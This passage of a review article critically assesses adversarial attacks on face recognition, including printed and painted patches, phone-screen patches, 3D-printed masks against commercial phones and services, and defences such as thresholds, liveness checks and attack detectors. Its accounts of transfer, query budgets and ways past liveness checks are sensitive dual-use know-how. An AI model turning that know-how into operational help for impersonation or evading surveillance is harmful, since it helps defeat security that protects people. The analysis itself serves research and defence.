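| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

GaP worked better on FaceNet and SphereFace than on ArcFace, the model used to design it. Much of this apparent transfer may reflect how easily FaceNet and SphereFace fail when something covers the forehead. The forehead row shows that a stranger's forehead, with no optimisation, already defeats FaceNet in 68.2% of cases. GaP adds only 18 percentage points to the unoptimised result on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

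The patch can still do harm, since an attacker has no reason to care why a target fails, but 86.4% is a poor guide to how well GaP would work against a sturdier system. Face-like patterns may also transfer because every recognition model has to respond to facial features. Wei and colleagues describe methods that use image generators to keep a patch close to natural facial features, which narrows the gap between the attacker's model and the target.

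In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for a minute indoors and a minute in daylight, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on the lighting and which photo collection supplied the other faces.

The paper gives no rates for the same people without the patch or with either control, so nobody can tell how much of FaceNet's near-total failure the pattern caused. A frame-by-frame rate also overstates how well a dodging attack works. If ArcFace gets about a third of the frames right, even a camera that takes one picture a second would recognise the wearer about 20 times a minute. A system that acts on a single match would identify the wearer, although one that requires seven matches in ten frames often might not. The researchers describe the trial as a proof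 of concept and acknowledge that they tested transfer only between convolutional networks, the older design that scans an image with small filters.

### Newer networks

*Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) extends the comparison to transformers, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image. Its patterns are face-paint stripes and chevrons. The program can adjust only their colours, width and angle, so that a person can copy them by hand. The researchers computed patterns on four models and tested them on ten, including the transformers SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace.

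Random patterns again affected the weaker models most. In a digital test of 100 random designs, one reduced a FaceNet model's accuracy from 97% to 27%. None of the designs reduced the accuracy of any of the three transformers below 97%.

For the physical test, painters applied a random pattern and two optimised ones to 20 people. The table shows how accurately seven of the models matched photos of the same person, with thresholds set on photos of people without paint. The last column is for the most effective pattern, chevrons computed on TransFace.

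| Model | Design | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 version) | Convolutional | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
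| EdgeFace | Transformer | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

The pattern barely hid anyone from the model it was designed to fool, yet it defeated FaceNet, which wasn't used to design it, about half the time. As with GaP, which model was attacked mattered more than whether the attacker had access to it. Neither the transformers' newer design nor model size fully explains the difference, because two of the three IResNets held up at least as well as the transformers, and the smallest IResNet did best of all.

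These results don't show that transformers resist wearable patches in general. A few painted stripes give an attacker far less freedom than a printed sticker with thousands of independent pixels, and the physical test photos were sharp and evenly lit, which favours the recogniser. None of these studies tested a hat sticker or GaP against a transformer.

A patch on a phone screen, described in *From Pixels to Reality* the same month, does have that freedom. The researchers computed it on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together and tested it on MobileFaceNet, a small model from 2018, with five volunteers holding the phone near their mouths. The average similarity was 0.17, or 0.15 with a total variation penalty, which makes the patch smoother. It was 0.30 when the phone showed the pattern from *Adversarial Mask*, but that pattern was designed to cover half the face, so a phone screen puts it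 at a disadvantage. The researchers argue that the penalty is unnecessary on a screen, though on this model the smoother patch lowered similarity slightly more.

### The same network behind a different detector

An attack computed on an exact copy of the target's recognition network may still fail, because the face detector determines which part of the picture the network receives. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) added faint digital noise to 3,000 celebrity photos and changed the detector while keeping the same ArcFace model. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attack and target used the same detector. With the worst mismatch, between MediaPipe and OpenCV, the success rate of one attack fell from 100% to 22%. The method used to shrink the image made little difference. Computing the noise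 over several detectors and shrinking methods at once improved transfer by up to 27%.

A printed patch has much stronger colours than this noise and may suffer less from a shifted crop, but the transfer tests on patches offer little evidence either way. The GaP researchers used one detector, MTCNN, to prepare faces for both ArcFace and FaceNet. Zolfi and colleagues also used MTCNN in the corridor, and tested their other models on faces cropped from the same videos. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system has to cope with both a different network and a different crop.

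## Tests on products in use, and defences

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. A commercial product uses a network and a match threshold that the attacker doesn't know, and it often checks that the face belongs to a live person.

The attack needed also depends on where the product is used. A locked phone or door usually requires impersonation, because a face that matches nobody won't unlock it. Under surveillance, dodging is enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that stadiums and exhibition halls often check visitors against a list of banned people and admit anyone else. A banned visitor can get in by dodging, but not by hiding from the face detector, because the gate stays shut until the system finds a face.

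### Online recognition services

The earliest of these product tests, by Sharif and colleagues in 2016, was purely digital. They enrolled ten people in Face++, a commercial online service, with the photos they had used for their own ten-person network. For each photo submitted, Face++ returned the three likeliest names with confidence scores, but no information about its model. Drawing randomly coloured glasses on the photos was enough for dodging on several images, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation. Their program tried 25 candidate frames at a time and used the returned scores to improve them.

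The program succeeded in all three runs for each of four pairs of attacker and target. It used an average of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries for the four pairs, while a free account allowed 50,000 a month. Sharif and colleagues concluded that limiting queries won't always stop an attack.

However, 25 queries is exactly one batch, which suggests that one of the random starting designs was enough for that pair. The target was Sharif, the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photos, so any glasses might have helped. Nobody printed or wore the frames. Impersonation is also easier against a service that recognises only ten people than against one that recognises thousands.

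*SAP-DIFF* (2025) describes impersonation patches that rely on transfer to commercial services. The table shows how often they succeeded when computed on FaceNet alone and on several models together.

| Service | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |

Using several models made a large difference on Face++ but a small one on Aliyun, so a result on one commercial service does not reliably predict results on the others.

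### Nineteen phones and a pair of glasses

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, January 2021) describes a demonstration by RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Testers wearing glasses with a computed pattern unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes, all except an iPhone 11. The 19 were Android phones from five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to flagships. RealAI also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name.

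This is a trade-press account of a company's own demonstration. It doesn't give the number of testers or attempts, or mention any trial with plain glasses or a printed photo. Such a trial matters because some phones of the period were easy to fool. *Facial Recognition Research* (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022), from the security firm IOActive, reports tests on five Android phones that used a single ordinary camera. Photos and masks with no adversarial pattern fooled every phone for at least one of five volunteers. If RealAI's phones were similar, weak liveness checks may explain its success as much as the glasses do.

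Kang does not explain why the iPhone resisted the attack. A plausible reason is that Apple's Face ID measures the shape of the face with projected infrared dots, and a pattern on a pair of glasses hardly changes that shape.

### 3D-printed faces

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) carried out a much better documented test in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. Some of them were affiliated with RealAI, so the two results are not fully independent. Their attack, AT3D, uses a coloured 3D print that covers the wearer's eyes and nose. The program adjusts the print's shape and colours, but only in ways that real faces vary.

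This restriction seems to help attacks transfer to other models. In digital tests on one commercial recognition service, flat patches over the eyes and nose succeeded at impersonation in 36% to 43% of cases, while AT3D succeeded in 87% to 88.5%.

For the physical test, Yang and colleagues made prints for 50 pairs of wearer and target. The wearers passed four commercial anti-spoofing services 46, 48, 41 and 48 times out of 50. The researchers also tested two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access terminals that also had infrared cameras. All four devices combine recognition with liveness checks. Wearers got in as their targets for 23 of 50 pairs on one device and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the others, but Yang and colleagues don't say which result belongs to which device. On the device tested with 50 pairs, 33 wearers scored above the match threshold, and the liveness check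 rejected ten of them.

It isn't clear how much of this success came from the adversarial computation. The program starts from a reconstruction of the target's face, so a plain replica might have opened some of the devices. The physical test had no control in which people wore an unaltered print of the target's eyes and nose.

### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

*From Pixels to Reality* also tested its phone-screen patch for dodging against a commercial recognition camera from an unnamed maker. Each of the five volunteers tried five personal patches five times, giving 125 trials for each type of pattern. Patches computed with the total variation (TV) penalty succeeded in 56% of trials, and those without it in 48%. Three earlier patterns, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

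These figures don't support the researchers' argument for dropping the TV penalty. They present better transfer as an advantage of their method and expect a patch without the penalty to have more expressive power, but the smoother patches made with it did better on the camera, MobileFaceNet and Face++. On Face++ they lowered the similarity to 0.755, compared with 0.777 without the penalty. The gap on the camera is only ten trials out of 125, which could easily be chance with five volunteers, so the results don't establish that TV helps.

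The researchers state that the camera still detected the person correctly with a blank screen or a random pattern, but they give no rate. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 24% to 28% came from the earlier patterns and how much from a phone in front of the mouth. The researchers told the manufacturer about their findings but did not test proprietary defences.

The volunteers were authorised users, so a successful attack at a door would only have locked them out. The result matters more for cameras used to detect banned visitors or monitor public places.

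### Thresholds, attempt limits and attendants

A stricter threshold is the easiest defence against weak impersonations. In the 2016 eyeglasses test, thresholds stopped the two weakest impersonations completely but did not affect the two strongest. Strict thresholds also make it easier to avoid recognition, so they are better suited to controlling entry at a door than to checking faces against a watchlist.

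Limiting attempts helps against attacks that work only occasionally. If each attempt has a one in six chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%

With 20 attempts, it rises to 97%. The real figures would probably be lower, because repeated attempts by one person in the same glasses tend to fail for the same reasons.

Online services also limit how fast customers can send queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* gives a rate of about three per second for the cheapest commercial Face++ plans and 20 per minute for Microsoft's free tier. The 10,000 to 20,000 queries used to make the paper's GaP patch would take one to two hours at the Face++ rate and eight to 17 hours at Microsoft's, so the limits would delay such an attack but not prevent it. They don't affect a pattern computed on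 a downloaded model.

A human attendant can catch objects that a recognition network does not check for, such as a patch on the forehead or a phone held against the mouth, but would find it harder to object to glasses. The GaP researchers concede that human observers would probably notice their patch in many settings. Sharif and colleagues point out that operators monitor face recognition at some airports, while somebody unlocking a phone may not need to look inconspicuous.

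### Depth, infrared and liveness checks

Depth cameras measure shape, and infrared cameras record how a surface reflects light that people can't see. Sample images from Yang and colleagues show that flat attacks stand out in both, while AT3D prints look much like a real face. Depth and infrared cameras therefore make an attack harder, but the prints still got past devices with these sensors in 39 of 80 trials.

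Presentation attack detection looks for signs that the camera is seeing a photo, a screen or a mask. It usually requires a separate model, according to *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026). Without it, many current recognition models accept a face on a computer screen. Patterned glasses are a difficult case even with this check, because the wearer is alive and most of the visible face is real skin.

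An attack that fools a research model can still fail against a product. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that uses printed photos held up under coloured light. It fooled a research anti-spoofing model 96% of the time, but two companies' products only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time. AT3D passed commercial anti-spoofing services 82% to 96% of the time. The attacks differed, and the products may have too. A printed photo is flat and lifeless, while AT3D puts a face-shaped object on a living person, so a product that stops photos may still accept a good 3D print.

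### Training on covered faces

Some failures occur because the network recognises covered faces poorly, rather than because of an optimised pattern. An operator can reduce these failures by training on faces with ordinary objects drawn over them, as Sharif and colleagues did with plain glasses in their 2019 study. Such pictures made up half of each training batch for the networks based on VGG. OpenFace needed more, up to 100 for every original photo in the larger network.

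Even after this training, generated frames with patterns computed to fool the trained networks still hid their wearers in almost every image. Training on adversarial examples has a similar weakness, according to the same paper's review of earlier work. Even the more successful versions protect only against particular kinds of change, such as small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch makes large changes to a small area.

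### A perfect detector that failed

Another defence is to train a second network to detect attacks. Sharif and colleagues built one based on a design that had done well in earlier research. It uses the signals from a middle layer of the recognition network to classify each picture as adversarial or normal. They trained it on 20 photos of each of 170 people, with an adversarial version of every photo. In a test on 20 people who were not in the training photos, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

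The researchers then modified their frame generator to fool the detector as well. An attack now succeeded only if the detector classified the picture as normal and the probability assigned to the wearer fell below 0.01, for dodging, or the probability assigned to the target rose above 0.92, for impersonation. The table shows the success rates on digital photos.

| People known to the network | Attack | Without detector | With detector |
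|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dodging | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | Impersonation | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Dodging | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Impersonation | 88% | 90% |

The detector made no meaningful difference to the success rates. Its perfect score was against attackers who were not trying to fool it. The second test is more relevant to security, although it assumes an attacker with full access to the detector. Without a copy, an attacker would find the detector harder to fool, and the researchers did not print the frames designed to fool it.

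The detector made the frames look less like real glasses, so an attendant might be more likely to notice them. A detector can therefore be useful even if it seldom catches a determined attacker by itself.

Other defences have also failed once attackers adapted to them. *Rethinking the Threat* reports that 77% of renewed attacks on a retrained defence still succeeded. Wei and colleagues suggest that software for removing image noise may neutralise a patch by treating it as noise. Such software would be cheap to add to an existing camera, but the 2019 eyeglasses paper cites several earlier defences that altered the image before recognition, and researchers found ways around those too. A defence of this kind needs testing against patterns computed with the noise removal included.

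### Dodging for privacy

People may have legitimate reasons to avoid recognition. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a customer who objects to face recognition in shops. Wei and colleagues likewise treat worn patterns as one way of removing identity from images, alongside blurring and special camera optics.

By their standard, a protected face should match neither its owner nor anybody else. Dodging patterns often fail this standard. With the *AdvHat* sticker, for example, strangers scored as closer matches than the wearer. In a police search, such a pattern could put an innocent person's name on the list of candidates. Wei and colleagues note that surveillance systems can also use body shape and gait, so the wearer may still be identified.

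Preventing the system from finding a face at all would avoid the risk to strangers. In a digital test in 2016, Sharif and colleagues changed pixels on 20 faces and hid 19 of them from Viola-Jones, then the most popular face detector. When they added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses before changing the pixels, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes.

Privacy eyewear that uses infrared often has this goal. Some glasses emit infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors record. Others block or reflect infrared, which can hide the eyes from a camera that relies on its own infrared lamp. Neither type needs a pattern tuned to a particular network, but how well they work depends on how the camera handles infrared.

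Glasses designed to prevent face detection can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues ran two newer detectors on published pictures of people wearing the Privacy Visor, light-emitting glasses from the early 2010s, and both found the faces.

### How serious is the threat?

The GaP researchers call their result "a practical and severe vulnerability" and a tangible threat to systems in use. Their evidence comes from ten people and downloadable models, and they acknowledge that the patch's effect on commercial systems is unknown.

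*Rethinking the Threat* reports a survey of 40 people who work in the industry. They rated cheap, visible attacks as more threatening than sophisticated ones. This challenges the assumption that the most technically refined attacks deserve the most concern, though the survey measured opinion, not how often attacks happen.

For impersonation, the IOActive test supports the respondents. Photos and masks unlocked every phone for at least one person, and an attacker facing such a phone has little reason to compute a pattern. The case for computed patterns is stronger for dodging. In the corridor test in *Adversarial Mask*, the adversarial fabric mask hid people far better than a plain blue one.

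That comparison used a downloadable model. None of the product tests described here reports success rates for a plain photo or an ordinary disguise on the same device, so they can't show how much an attacker gains by computing a pattern.
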